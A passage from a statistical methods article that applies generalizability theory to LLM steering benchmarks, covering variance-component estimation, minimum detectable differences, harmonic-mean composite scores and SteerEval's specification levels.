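| $cj$ | Judges who are strict on one concept | 0.004 | 40 | 0.00010 |
| $pj{:}c$ | Judges who are strict on one test prompt | 0.020 | 200 | 0.00010 |

The relative error variance adds up the five error terms that involve the method:

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{mc}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp:c}}{n_c n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mcj}}{n_c n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mpj:c,e}}{n_c n_p n_j}$$

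Absolute error also includes the five terms that shift all methods together:

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_c}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{p:c}}{n_c n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{cj}}{n_c n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pj:c}}{n_c n_p n_j}$$

The generalizability coefficient, the dependability coefficient and the minimum detectable difference (MDD) follow from these:

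$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2(\delta)} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2(\Delta)} \qquad \text{MDD} \approx 1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2(\delta)}$$

With the invented values, the relative error variance is 0.00985 and the absolute error variance is 0.02285. Eρ² is 0.80, Φ is 0.64, and the minimum detectable difference is 0.28 points. Half of the relative error variance comes from judges favoring particular methods. The variance component for this is only 0.010, but the design averages it over just two judges.

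The minimum detectable difference, 0.28 here, is the smallest observed gap between two methods that would be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap were exactly 0.28, about half of all benchmarks built this way would show a smaller, non-significant gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times as large, or 0.39.

The values in the table are invented because, as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full G-study with steering methods as the object of measurement.

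Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) come closest to a G-study in an appendix to *MetaSteer*, where they had three LLM judges score the replies of seven steering methods. For a second, open-ended task, they report that most of the variance lay between concepts and less came from model and judge, but they don't give the variance components. Differences between concepts cancel when all methods are tested on the same concepts, so this result has little bearing on how well the scores separate methods. The method-by-concept component does affect that separation, and their data should be enough to estimate it.

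*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports variance between and within concepts for variants of its own method, but no component for differences between methods. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), three judges scored the same 88,000 replies, which cover 20 concepts and 40 configurations per concept. The paper compares the judges by correlation. A G-study of those scores, with the configuration as the object of measurement, would need no new replies.

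### Estimating components from a small table

In the simplest design there is one score for each method and concept, and the model shrinks to

$$X_{mc} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_c + \nu_{mc,e}$$

A method's average over $n_c$ concepts contains its own effect and the average of its interactions. The concept effects are the same in every method's average, so they add nothing to the differences. The variance between method averages is therefore expected to be $\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mc,e}/n_c$. Analysis of variance multiplies the observed variance by $n_c$ and calls the result a *mean square*:

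$$MS_m = \frac{n_c}{n_m - 1}\sum_m (\bar X_m - \bar X)^2 \qquad E[MS_m] = n_c\,\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mc,e}$$

The same argument for concepts gives $E[MS_c] = n_m\,\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_{mc,e}$. The third mean square uses what remains in each cell after subtracting both effects:

$$MS_{mc} = \frac{\sum_{m,c} (X_{mc} - \bar X_m - \bar X_c + \bar X)^2}{(n_m - 1)(n_c - 1)} \qquad E[MS_{mc}] = \sigma^2_{mc,e}$$

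Setting each observed mean square equal to its expectation and solving gives the estimators:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{mc,e} = MS_{mc} \qquad \hat\sigma^2_m = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mc}}{n_c} \qquad \hat\sigma^2_c = \frac{MS_c - MS_{mc}}{n_m}$$

The second of the earlier invented tables, in which the order of the methods reversed on one concept, makes a good exercise. The number in brackets after each score is what remains after subtracting both effects:

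| | Enjoyable experiences | Rental services | Academic papers | Mathematical roots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 1.0 (−0.5) | 1.4 (0.1) | 1.2 (0.1) | 1.2 (0.3) | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.2 (0.0) | 0.9 (−0.1) | 1.0 (0.2) | 0.5 (−0.1) | 0.9 |
| Added vector | 1.4 (0.5) | 0.7 (0.0) | 0.2 (−0.3) | 0.1 (−0.2) | 0.6 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The method averages differ from the overall average by 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so $MS_m = \frac{4}{2} \times 0.18 = 0.36$. For the concepts, $MS_c = \frac{3}{3} \times 0.20 = 0.20$. The squares of the numbers in brackets add up to 0.80, and dividing by 2 × 3 gives $MS_{mc} = 0.133$. The variance components are 0.133 for the interaction and residual combined, 0.057 for methods and 0.022 for concepts. With four concepts, the relative error variance is 0.133/4 = 0.033 and Eρ² is 0.63.

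In the first invented table, which had the same averages and no interaction, the method component is 0.09. The second table's component is lower by 0.033, which equals the relative error variance. Some of the spread between the second table's averages is due to which four concepts were included, and the subtraction in the estimator removes that part. Stanford AIMS Lab shows the same effect with simulated test-takers of known ability. The uncorrected variance of their estimated abilities was too high by the average squared standard error.

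The gap of 0.6 points between the steering prompt and the added vector is just below the minimum detectable difference for this table, which is 0.63. We calculate this threshold with a factor of 2.45 because the estimate of the error variance has only (3 − 1)(4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom. The factor 1.96 assumes that we know the error variance, and using it would lower the threshold to 0.51 and make the gap seem significant.

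The formula also pools all pairs of methods. The standard error of a difference averages 0.26 in this table, but it is 0.20 between the steering prompt and fine-tuning and 0.34 between the steering prompt and the added vector, because those two methods do well on different concepts. A single threshold is a useful guide, but someone comparing one particular pair should analyze that pair's own differences.

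### Fitting the full design

The full design has more mean squares, but the principle is the same. For the components that matter in comparisons between methods, with $MS_{res}$ for the residual mean square, the estimators are

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat\sigma^2_{mpj:c,e} &= MS_{res} \\
\hat\sigma^2_{mp:c} &= (MS_{mp:c} - MS_{res})/n_j \\
\hat\sigma^2_{mcj} &= (MS_{mcj} - MS_{res})/n_p \\
\hat\sigma^2_{mj} &= (MS_{mj} - MS_{mcj})/(n_c n_p) \\
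\hat\sigma^2_{mc} &= (MS_{mc} - MS_{mp:c} - MS_{mcj} + MS_{res})/(n_p n_j) \\
\hat\sigma^2_m &= (MS_m - MS_{mc} - MS_{mj} + MS_{mcj})/(n_c n_p n_j)
\end{aligned}$$

The $n$'s here come from the G-study, while those in the error formulas come from whichever design the investigator wants to assess.

Most researchers now leave this work to software that uses *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML). The program assumes that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution and searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood treats the estimated overall mean as if it were the true one, which makes the variances come out too small. The restricted version corrects for this, much as a sample variance has $n - 1$ in its denominator. In the R package lme4, the model for a steering benchmark is

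```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|method) + (1|concept) + (1|judge)
     + (1|concept:prompt)
     + (1|method:concept) + (1|method:concept:prompt)
     + (1|method:judge) + (1|concept:judge)
     + (1|concept:prompt:judge)
     + (1|method:concept:judge), data = scores, REML = TRUE)
```

The program reports the remaining component, $mpj{:}c,e$, as the residual. Writing `concept:prompt` instead of `prompt` keeps the first test prompt of one concept separate from that of another.

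For balanced data, REML and mean squares normally give the same estimates. Kishore found them identical to three decimals on the simulated ratings. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) relies on this equivalence to use mean squares for a design in which seven LLMs scored all of the material. The two methods differ when a mean-square estimate is negative, because REML estimates cannot go below zero.

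Bayesian fitting starts from the same model and adds a prior distribution for each variance. It produces a distribution of plausible values, which Stanford AIMS Lab contrasts with *empirical Bayes*, where only the best-supported value is kept. The extra work is worthwhile when a facet has few conditions. In Kishore's data, the three judges' severity had an estimated variance of 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The upper end implies a standard deviation of about 2 between judges' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 5, which is close to impossible. A prior that makes such values unlikely would narrow the interval. But with only five steering methods, the prior also strongly influences the method component, so the investigator should try at least two priors and report the results from each.

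(All of these approaches treat a score as a number on an evenly spaced scale, which is questionable for harmonic means with many zeros.)

### Negative estimates and missing cells

The estimated method component can be negative, even though a true variance can't, because it is calculated from the difference between two mean squares. In a small study, the method averages may by chance lie closer together than the interaction alone would lead us to expect, which makes $MS_m$ smaller than $MS_{mc}$. A small negative value usually means that the true component is close to zero or that the study was too small to estimate it.

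Negative estimates are commonly replaced with zero, and the timing of the replacement can affect other estimates. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps the negative values while solving for the lower-order components and sets them to zero only for reporting. Suppose that $MS_{res}$ is 0.12, $MS_{mcj}$ is 0.07 and $MS_{mj}$ is 0.22, with 20 concepts and five test prompts each. The $mcj$ component is then −0.01, and the $mj$ component is (0.22 − 0.07)/100 = 0.0015. Replacing −0.01 with zero before solving for the $mj$ component would give (0.22 − 0.12)/100 = 0.0010, which is a third less and would underestimate how much judges favor particular methods.

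*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, sets negative variance estimates to zero before computing its coefficients. This is standard and usually harmless, but it biases the estimates upward on average because it removes errors in only one direction. A careful report would list the components affected.

Missing scores are a bigger practical problem. When cells are empty, the mean squares no longer have the simple expectations above. An investigator can cut the data down to a complete block or switch to REML, which works with missing scores. Cutting can discard a lot of data. In one of Anand's comparisons, a judge returned so many empty replies that Anand had to drop that judge and 12 of the 50 questions. In Kishore's test of REML, deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

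Missing ratings in steering benchmarks may not be random. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Azure's content filter flagged the judge instructions as policy violations and blocked fewer than 0.2% of the judge calls, which is too few to matter. With concepts such as violence or self-harm, however, a filter would probably block the replies that express the concept most strongly, and the best steering method would lose its highest scores. REML does not correct for gaps that depend on the missing scores. The investigator should count missing ratings by method and concept, and use a judge without a filter if the counts are uneven.

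### What one reply or one rating leaves mixed together

A language model sampled at a temperature above zero can give a good reply to a test prompt on one attempt and a poor one on the next. If each method answers each test prompt only once, the $mp{:}c$ component includes this variation, because a good reply could come from chance or from a method that suits the prompt. Adding judges doesn't separate the two, since they all rate the same reply.

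Suppose that 0.07 of the 0.10 for $mp{:}c$ in the first table comes from randomness in generation. With 20 concepts and five test prompts each, the component adds 0.00100 to the relative error variance. Increasing the number of judges from two to four doesn't change that figure. Having each method answer every prompt twice lowers it to (0.03 + 0.07/2)/100 = 0.00065, and doubling the number of test prompts lowers it to 0.00050. New test prompts are always at least as good as repeated replies because they average out both the 0.03 and the 0.07. Repetition therefore makes sense mainly when good test prompts are scarce.

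Separating the two sources requires at least two replies to the same test prompt. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives the estimators for a design with several replies to each scenario, all scored by the same $K$ judges. The mean square between replies to the same scenario has expectation $\sigma^2_\varepsilon + K\sigma^2_\beta$, where $\sigma^2_\beta$ is the variance from generation and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ is the residual noise in the judges' ratings. Subtracting the residual mean square and dividing by $K$ gives an estimate of the generation variance. In a steering benchmark, repeating a tenth of the test prompts would probably be enough, with REML to handle the imbalance.

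In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, padding and paraphrases, and measured how often a model's answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. For some models, the changes in wording accounted for up to half of the variance in performance. Each model answered each version only once, so the paper describes this figure as an upper bound that may include randomness in the answers.

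Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, avoided the problem by having ten LLMs rate over 100,000 words five times each, on scales such as arousal and morality. The model-word interaction made up 16.9% of the variance on average, separate from the noise between repetitions. To check whether an interaction this large could arise by chance, they simulated 100 data sets with no interaction for each scale and fitted the same statistical model. The interaction component stayed below 0.033%. The same check works for any component in a steering G-study.

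With one judge call per reply, the highest interaction component includes the judge's randomness, which is why it has an $e$ in its subscript. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), in which 16 LLMs rated school lessons, reports the interaction and the noise as one term, as is usual.

It seems possible to compute a study's noise floor from a single run, though Anand argues otherwise. When every reply gets one call, both parts of the term have the same divisor, so the investigator needs only their sum to get the error variance of that design. But the investigator can't predict how much a second or third call per reply would help.

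Repeated calls can also mislead. Anand made three calls per rating, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical copies because the service relaying the requests had stored the first answer and returned it again. This would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent. The same can happen without a software fault if a judge always gives the same rating under the same instruction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends varying the wording of the judge instruction instead. In 200 simulated studies with 210 people and three wordings, analysis of variance recovered the wording component correctly on average, even for a judge that always repeats its rating under the same instruction, though any single estimate was imprecise with three wordings.

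Other economies in the design have similar effects:

| If the design has only one | then the investigator cannot separate | and as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Reply per method and test prompt | Luck in generation from $\sigma^2_{mp:c}$ | Nobody can say what repeated replies would gain |
| Call per judge and reply | The judge's randomness from $\sigma^2_{mpj:c,e}$ | Nobody can say what repeated calls would gain |
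| Test prompt per concept | $\sigma^2_{mp:c}$ from $\sigma^2_{mc}$ | The choice between more concepts and more test prompts is a guess |
| Judge | $\sigma^2_{mj}$ from $\sigma^2_m$ | Eρ² is too high and the minimum detectable difference too small |
| Trained copy of each method | Variation between copies from $\sigma^2_m$ | The same |

The first three mostly affect planning, since the error variance of the existing design is still correct. The last two are worse because they move error into the method component, where it counts as real differences between methods.

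### Few methods and wide intervals

Most steering papers compare between three and a dozen methods, so they estimate the method variance component from only that many averages. Even if the averages contained no error, five methods would give a 95% interval from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 42 objects, the number of systems in Anand's study, the interval would be 0.68 to 1.6 times the estimate. Adding concepts or judges would not narrow either interval.

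*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how bad this can get in a large study. Gringras scored 60,112 answers from six language models on four safety benchmarks, using plain requests and three kinds of scaffold. A scaffold is software that, for example, splits a task into parts or has a second copy of the model criticize the answer. In the study's generalizability analysis, the model is the object of measurement, and benchmarks and scaffolds are random facets with four conditions each, counting plain requests as a scaffold condition.

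One combination of model and benchmark was missing, because another version of Gemini had answered all of those requests, so Gringras left Gemini out and analyzed the 80 average scores of the other five models. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251. To find its uncertainty, Gringras drew five models at random with replacement from the original five, recalculated the coefficient, and repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879. Reasonable changes to the analysis also moved the estimate a long way:

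| Analysis | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, complete design | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Data before exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| REML with all six models | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

Gringras concludes that a single composite safety score is no basis for deciding to release a model, while accepting that the data don't prove the score unreliable. That is a fair reading. The interval is rough because drawing five models from five with replacement gives only about 3.4 different models on average, though a better way of calculating it would not make up for having only five models.

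We can use the same figures to estimate the minimum detectable difference, which is more useful. Gringras reports a model component of about 0.00069. With a coefficient of 0.251, this implies a relative error variance of about 0.0021 and a minimum detectable difference of about 13 percentage points. The overall safety rates of the five models run from 66.8% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 80.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, so even the largest gap is borderline. Four of the five models are within 4 points of each other and can't be distinguished. The main source of error is that different models do well on different benchmarks. If we treat this as the only source, the error variance has (5 − 1)(4 − 1) = 12 degrees of freedom, and the interval for the minimum detectable difference is roughly 9 to 21 points, which is wide but still usable for deciding between two models.

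Anand recommends reporting the minimum detectable difference first because its formula, unlike the one for Eρ², does not include the method component, which has only $n_m - 1$ degrees of freedom. In Anand's data, the bootstrap interval was about ±7% for the minimum detectable difference and more than 100% for the system variance.

Eρ² also depends on which methods are compared, so including a very weak baseline can raise it. With the relative error variance of 0.00985 from the first example, a method component of 0.040 gives an Eρ² of 0.80. If dropping one very weak method reduces the component to 0.010, Eρ² falls to 0.50, although the benchmark is as precise as before and the minimum detectable difference is still 0.28. Similarly, when Anand restricted the analysis to ten current frontier models, the systems' share of the variance dropped to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets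 of questions.

The advantage of the minimum detectable difference is smaller in a typical steering benchmark than in Anand's study. Anand says that the error variance has tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, but the system-by-judge component has only (42 − 1)(9 − 1) = 328. With five steering methods and two judges, it would have 4. This component made up half of the relative error in the first example, so the threshold of 0.28 would be very uncertain. Using four judges instead of two would raise the degrees of freedom to 12 and halve that part of the error.

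## Handling composite and bounded scores

The variance model in the last section adds up effects and assumes the error is about the same size everywhere. AxBench's harmonic-mean score fits this poorly because it drops to zero when any of its three ratings is zero and cannot exceed 2.

### How one low rating takes over

Suppose two replies are equally full of the concept and equally on topic. One is awkwardly written, and the judge rates its fluency 1. The other is slightly worse and gets a 0. With the ratings in the order concept, instruction, fluency, their scores are

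$$(2, 2, 1):\ \frac{3}{\frac12 + \frac12 + \frac11} = 1.5 \qquad\qquad (2, 2, 0):\ 0$$

A reader who sees only the composite would think the model was well controlled in one case and out of control in the other. Raising the first reply's fluency from 1 to 2 would have added just 0.5. Three ratings of 0, 1 or 2 can produce only five composite values (0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2), and 19 of the 27 combinations give 0.

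The jump also magnifies noise. If a judge is equally likely to rate fluency 1 or 2 and the other ratings are 2, the composite is either 1.5 or 2, with a variance of 0.06. If the judge is equally likely to rate fluency 0 or 1, the composite is either 0 or 1.5, with a variance of 0.56. The error variance is nine times as large in the second case, although the fluency rating varies by the same amount in both.

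Some of these zeros come from truncated replies, not from steering. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, steered models towards several hundred concepts and capped the length of the replies, so many replies stopped mid-sentence. They told the judge not to penalize this, but still to give a fluency of 0 to any reply that breaks off mid-word, so one more token could finish the word and raise the score from 0 to 2.

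A finer scale reduces the problem. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from 0 to 4. If the other two ratings are perfect, a drop in fluency from 1 to 0 lowers the composite score by half of that scale, compared with three quarters of the scale in AxBench.

### Averaging before or after

Here are two replies each from two invented methods.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Average ratings | Harmonic mean of the averages | Average of the harmonic means |
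|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Method B | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 1) | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Method A never produces a usable reply that contains the concept, while method B does so half the time. Averaging each rating across replies before taking the harmonic mean hides this difference. The resulting score is also always at least as high as the average of the harmonic means for individual replies, because the harmonic mean is concave.

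Most steering papers seem to combine the ratings into a composite first and average afterwards. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) both do this. The figures in Xu and colleagues are consistent with the same order. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B had an average concept rating of 1.16 on one group of concepts and a composite of 1.38. If that composite had been calculated from averaged ratings, the model's instruction and fluency ratings would have to be about 1.5 out of 4, which is hard to believe of an unmodified model answering ordinary questions.

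The order of averaging and taking the harmonic mean also matters when combining judges. Suppose two judges give a reply 2 for concept and instruction but disagree on fluency, with a 0 and a 1. The average of their composites is 0.75, but the composite of their average ratings is 1.0. As a panel grows, an average rating of exactly zero becomes rarer, so averaging first makes scores rise with the number of judges. This violates the D-study assumption that extra judges improve precision without changing the expected score. An investigator should therefore compute the harmonic mean for each reply and judge before averaging.

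### Keeping the three ratings apart

Multivariate generalizability theory, which Cronbach and his colleagues included in their 1972 book, avoids combining the ratings too early. Concept, instruction and fluency become three fixed variables, since nobody regards them as a sample of possible ratings. Each effect in the model then has a covariance matrix in place of a single variance. For methods, it is

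$$\Sigma_m = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma^2_m(c) & \sigma_m(c,i) & \sigma_m(c,f) \\ \sigma_m(c,i) & \sigma^2_m(i) & \sigma_m(i,f) \\ \sigma_m(c,f) & \sigma_m(i,f) & \sigma^2_m(f) \end{pmatrix}$$

In this matrix, $c$, $i$ and $f$ stand for the concept, instruction and fluency ratings. The diagonal holds each rating's variance component. The off-diagonal entries show whether methods that do well on one rating also do well on another. In steering, these entries may well be negative. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two models and found no activation-based method that expressed the concept more strongly than their main prompting baseline without also causing more side effects overall.

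The covariances need no special software. An investigator can add the concept and instruction ratings of each reply, run the usual analysis on the sum, and solve for the covariance of any effect:

$$\sigma(c,i) = \tfrac12\left[\sigma^2(c+i) - \sigma^2(c) - \sigma^2(i)\right]$$

The relative error matrix $\Sigma_\delta$ uses the same divisors as before, beginning with $\Sigma_{mc}/n_c$. For a composite with weights $w$, the generalizability coefficient is

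$$E\rho^2 = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_m\, w}{w^\top \Sigma_m\, w + w^\top \Sigma_\delta\, w}$$

Take these invented matrices:

$$\Sigma_m = \begin{pmatrix} 0.16 & -0.06 & -0.04 \\ -0.06 & 0.06 & 0.03 \\ -0.04 & 0.03 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Sigma_\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.020 & -0.002 & -0.002 \\ -0.002 & 0.010 & 0.004 \\ -0.002 & 0.004 & 0.010 \end{pmatrix}$$

Taken separately, the ratings have coefficients of 0.89 for concept, 0.86 for instruction and 0.80 for fluency. For an equally weighted average, we sum the nine entries of each matrix and divide by 9, which gives variances of 0.0133 for methods and 0.0044 for error. The average's coefficient is 0.75, lower than that of any single rating, because methods that gain on concept lose on the other two, so averaging cancels out real differences between methods.

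Giving the concept score half the weight and the other two a quarter each raises the coefficient to 0.81, and using the concept score alone raises it to 0.89. But the weights should be chosen to reflect what users care about, not to raise the coefficient. If only the concept score counted, a method that turned every reply into incoherent text about the target concept could rank first.

The formula works for any weighted sum, but a harmonic mean has no fixed weights. When all three ratings are 2, a small change in any of them moves the harmonic mean by a third as much. When fluency is 1 and the other two ratings are 2, a small change in fluency moves the mean by 0.75 times as much, and the same change in concept moves it by only 0.19 times as much. The composite also depends heavily on how often a rating is exactly zero, which the covariance matrices leave out.

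### Analyzing a harmonic mean anyway

Treating each reply's harmonic mean as an ordinary score is defensible. If concepts, test prompts and judges are independent random samples, any score with a finite variance splits into uncorrelated main effects and interactions, whatever its distribution. The mean-square estimators don't require a normal distribution either, so a D-study can still predict the error variance of an average composite. However, the components are harder to interpret. A large method-by-concept interaction could mean that methods suit different concepts, or that some methods produce bad writing on a few concepts, which brings their composite scores there to zero. Confidence intervals that assume normal distributions are also unreliable.

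Bootstrapping over concepts, with all the replies and ratings for each concept kept together, gives a better interval for the gap between two methods. Gringras applied the same kind of resampling to models. The interval accounts only for the resampled facets. Resampling works poorly with two judges because half of all draws would contain the same judge twice, so the variance components remain the better guide for judges.

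Neither approach shows why a method won, which requires analyzing the ratings separately. Yang and colleagues report all three ratings and leave the composite out of their 15 main metrics, although they still use it to choose steering factors. Jørgensen and Hansen relabeled SAE directions and used the concept rating to check whether the new labels were right, because the composite also reflects how well the model writes and follows instructions. Making three comparisons instead of one raises the chance of a false positive. A simple correction replaces the factor 1.96 in the minimum detectable difference with 2.39.

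### Floors and ceilings

If every method scores 0 on every concept, all the variance components are zero and the generalizability coefficient is 0/0. The judges agree perfectly, as examiners would if a class of six-year-olds sat a calculus paper. This agreement says nothing about whether the benchmark could distinguish between methods on concepts that some of them can produce. (Scores close to this floor are common when the target is an exact wording.)

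A bounded score must have low variance when its mean is near the floor. A score between 0 and 2 with mean $\mu$ has a variance of at most $\mu(2-\mu)$, which is 1 when the mean is 1 but only 0.36 when it is 0.2. In one setting of AxBench, Wu and colleagues report an average of 0.001 for the supervised steering vector. Since any composite above zero is at least 1, at most three of about 2,500 replies can have scored above zero.

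Including methods that score at the floor distorts the analysis of the others. If three of five methods have a residual variance of 0.20 and the other two score at the floor and have none, the pooled estimate is 0.12. A standard error based on that estimate would be 23% too small for comparing the first three. The floor can also create an interaction. If method A scores 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on three concepts and method B scores 0 on all of them, the analysis treats part of the concepts' difficulty as a method-by-concept effect. B might have shown the same order of difficulty as A on easier concepts.

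When many scores are zero, it helps to split the mean into the share of scores above zero and the mean of those scores. Cowley and colleagues built 400 steering vectors for temperatures and forms of water. On Gemma-2-2B, the mean composite was 0.40 when they steered at layer 10 and 0.32 at layer 15. The number of vectors that scored 0 at every steering factor rose from 153 to 191, while the mean of the rest fell only from about 0.65 to 0.61, so most of the drop came from the increase in vectors that scored 0.

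Ceiling effects cause the same problem as floor effects. If every method gets the maximum fluency rating of 2, the rating can't distinguish between them, so a small variance component for fluency isn't evidence that steering is harmless.

### Linear and logistic models

Yes-or-no labels are the extreme case of a bounded score. Messing analyzed them with a linear model and then with a logistic model, which models the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$ instead of the probability $p$. In the safety data, judges labeled 94% of the items safe. In a second data set, judges compared pairs of replies on political questions and chose the first reply about a third of the time. The table gives each source's percentage of the variance.

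| | Safety, linear | Safety, logistic | Pairs, linear | Pairs, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item × judge | 44.2 | 87.0 | 37.8 | 37.5 |
| Items within a category | 17.9 | 7.2 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Repeated calls (residual) | 28.5 | 1.8 | 39.8 | 19.1 |

The item-by-judge share of variance nearly doubled for safety and stayed the same for pairs. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale. Going from 94% to 99% safe adds 1.84 to the log-odds, but going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.20. Small differences between judges on nearly unanimous items therefore look large in a logistic model.

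Messing concludes that the components rank in the same order in the linear and logistic models. This holds for the item-by-judge component in the safety data, but for pairs, repeated calls were the largest source of variance in the linear model and only the third largest in the logistic one.

The 87% isn't a corrected version of the 44%, either. The residual variance in a logistic model is fixed by convention at $\pi^2/3 \approx 3.29$. If this is 1.8% of the total, the item-by-judge component, at 87%, must be about 159, which is a standard deviation of 12.6 in log-odds. A judge one standard deviation from even odds would give the rarer label about three times in a million calls. Messing made 120 calls per item and judge, too few to distinguish three in a million from one in a thousand, so the size of the component must depend largely on the model's assumption that effects are normally distributed.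 Logistic models don't remove the ceiling problem, because a judge that always gives the same answer has infinite log-odds.

Messing considers the linear model adequate when the rate is between 30% and 70%, and keeps it as the main analysis because its components are easier to interpret and to use in a D-study. That range corresponds roughly to averages of 0.6 to 1.4 on AxBench's scale and 1.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. AxBench's averages for prompting fall inside the range, while those for DiffMean (0.16 to 0.32) are well below it. In the results of Xu and colleagues for Gemma, prompting averages about 3.1, which is above the range, and principal component analysis averages about 1.1, which is just below it. Variance components from a benchmark of easy concepts are therefore a poor basis for planning a benchmark of hard ones, even if both use the same scale.

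An ordered logistic model is a useful check for single ratings. It estimates how far the underlying quality must rise before the judge gives the next higher score, so it doesn't assume that the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 1 to 2.

### Which scale to analyze

| Case | Scale to analyze |
|---|---|
| The claim concerns a published composite, and most averages are near the middle of the scale | The harmonic mean of each reply and judge, in a linear model, with a bootstrap interval for the gap |
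| The designer can still choose the composite | The three ratings with their covariance matrices, then a weighted sum |
| The question is why one method beats another | Each rating separately |
| Many composites are zero | The share above zero, and the average of the rest |
| The outcome is yes or no, with rates outside 30% to 70% | Both probabilities and log-odds, with the gap reported in percentage points |
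| Every reply scores zero | None of these; report the count and test easier concepts |

In the last case, the count still limits which success rates are plausible. If none of 100 independent replies succeeds, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

The investigator should choose the scale before seeing the results, because the choice can determine which method scores highest. On broad personality concepts, Xu and colleagues found that DiffMean and prompting with three examples both had a composite score of 3.10 on Gemma-2-9B. On the concept rating alone, DiffMean scored 3.16 and prompting scored 2.71.

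## Measuring the effect of specification level

A user can ask for an enthusiastic reply, a reply that celebrates, or a reply that contains the word "hooray". Each request is more specific than the last, and a steering method that works for the first may fail for the third. Xu and colleagues built the SteerEval benchmark to measure how well methods work at each level of specification. Its results table is detailed enough for a small G-study with specification level as a facet.

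### One target at three levels

Level 1 (L1) targets specify what to express, level 2 (L2) targets specify how to express it, and level 3 (L3) targets specify a concrete feature of the text. The scheme comes from David Marr's 1982 distinction between the goal of a computation, the procedure for achieving it, and the physical implementation.

One of the SteerEval targets is to increase redundancy. At L2 this becomes "immediate paraphrase", or saying something and then restating it. At L3 the reply must include the characters "(i.e.,". Here are four invented replies to someone asking how to store parsley.

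| Reply | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand it in water in the fridge. | No | No | No |
| Put it in water in the fridge. Cold is good for it, and so is water. So, water and the fridge. | Yes | No | No |
| Keep the stems hydrated. In other words, stand them in water. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep the stems hydrated (i.e., stand them in water). | Slightly | Yes | Yes |

The last reply meets the narrowest target but is hardly redundant. The levels are therefore better understood as three different targets than as three degrees of difficulty, and success at L3 doesn't guarantee success at L1.

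### Concepts, questions and scores

SteerEval covers three domains: language features, sentiment and personality. Each domain has eight concepts at each of three levels, which makes 72 concepts in total. Every concept has 70 training questions, five validation questions and 30 test questions, each with one answer that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. A language model wrote all of this material, and human annotators reviewed it. In a random fifth of the data, 94.1% of items passed their check.

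The test prompts are nested in concepts, as in AxBench, but here the language model wrote prompts for each concept and then rewrote them so that they wouldn't invite the concept. For pride, "How did you achieve such great success?" becomes a question about which mentors and teammates helped. An ordinary answer would express gratitude, so a proud one is probably due to steering. The rewriting only partly worked, since unsteered Gemma-2-9B still averaged 1.19 out of 4 at L1.

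Xu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zero-shot prompting puts a steering prompt before the question, and three-shot prompting also adds three pairs of example answers. The other three methods add a vector at one layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) and DiffMean compute this vector directly from activations, while RePS trains it on the answer pairs to make the model more likely to give the answer with the concept than the one without it. For these three methods, they chose the steering factor that worked best for each concept on the validation questions.

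GPT-4.1 mini was the only judge. It rated concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 4, and the main score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For each base model, the results table has one average per method, domain and level. Each average covers 240 replies (eight concepts with 30 questions each).

### A decomposition with random levels

The table below shows the harmonic-mean scores for Gemma, averaged over the three domains. It leaves out the unsteered model, which isn't a steering method and would inflate the differences between methods. The numbers in brackets are what remains after subtracting the method and level effects.

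| | L1 | L2 | L3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 2.96 (−0.52) | 3.21 (−0.21) | 3.12 (0.73) | 3.10 |
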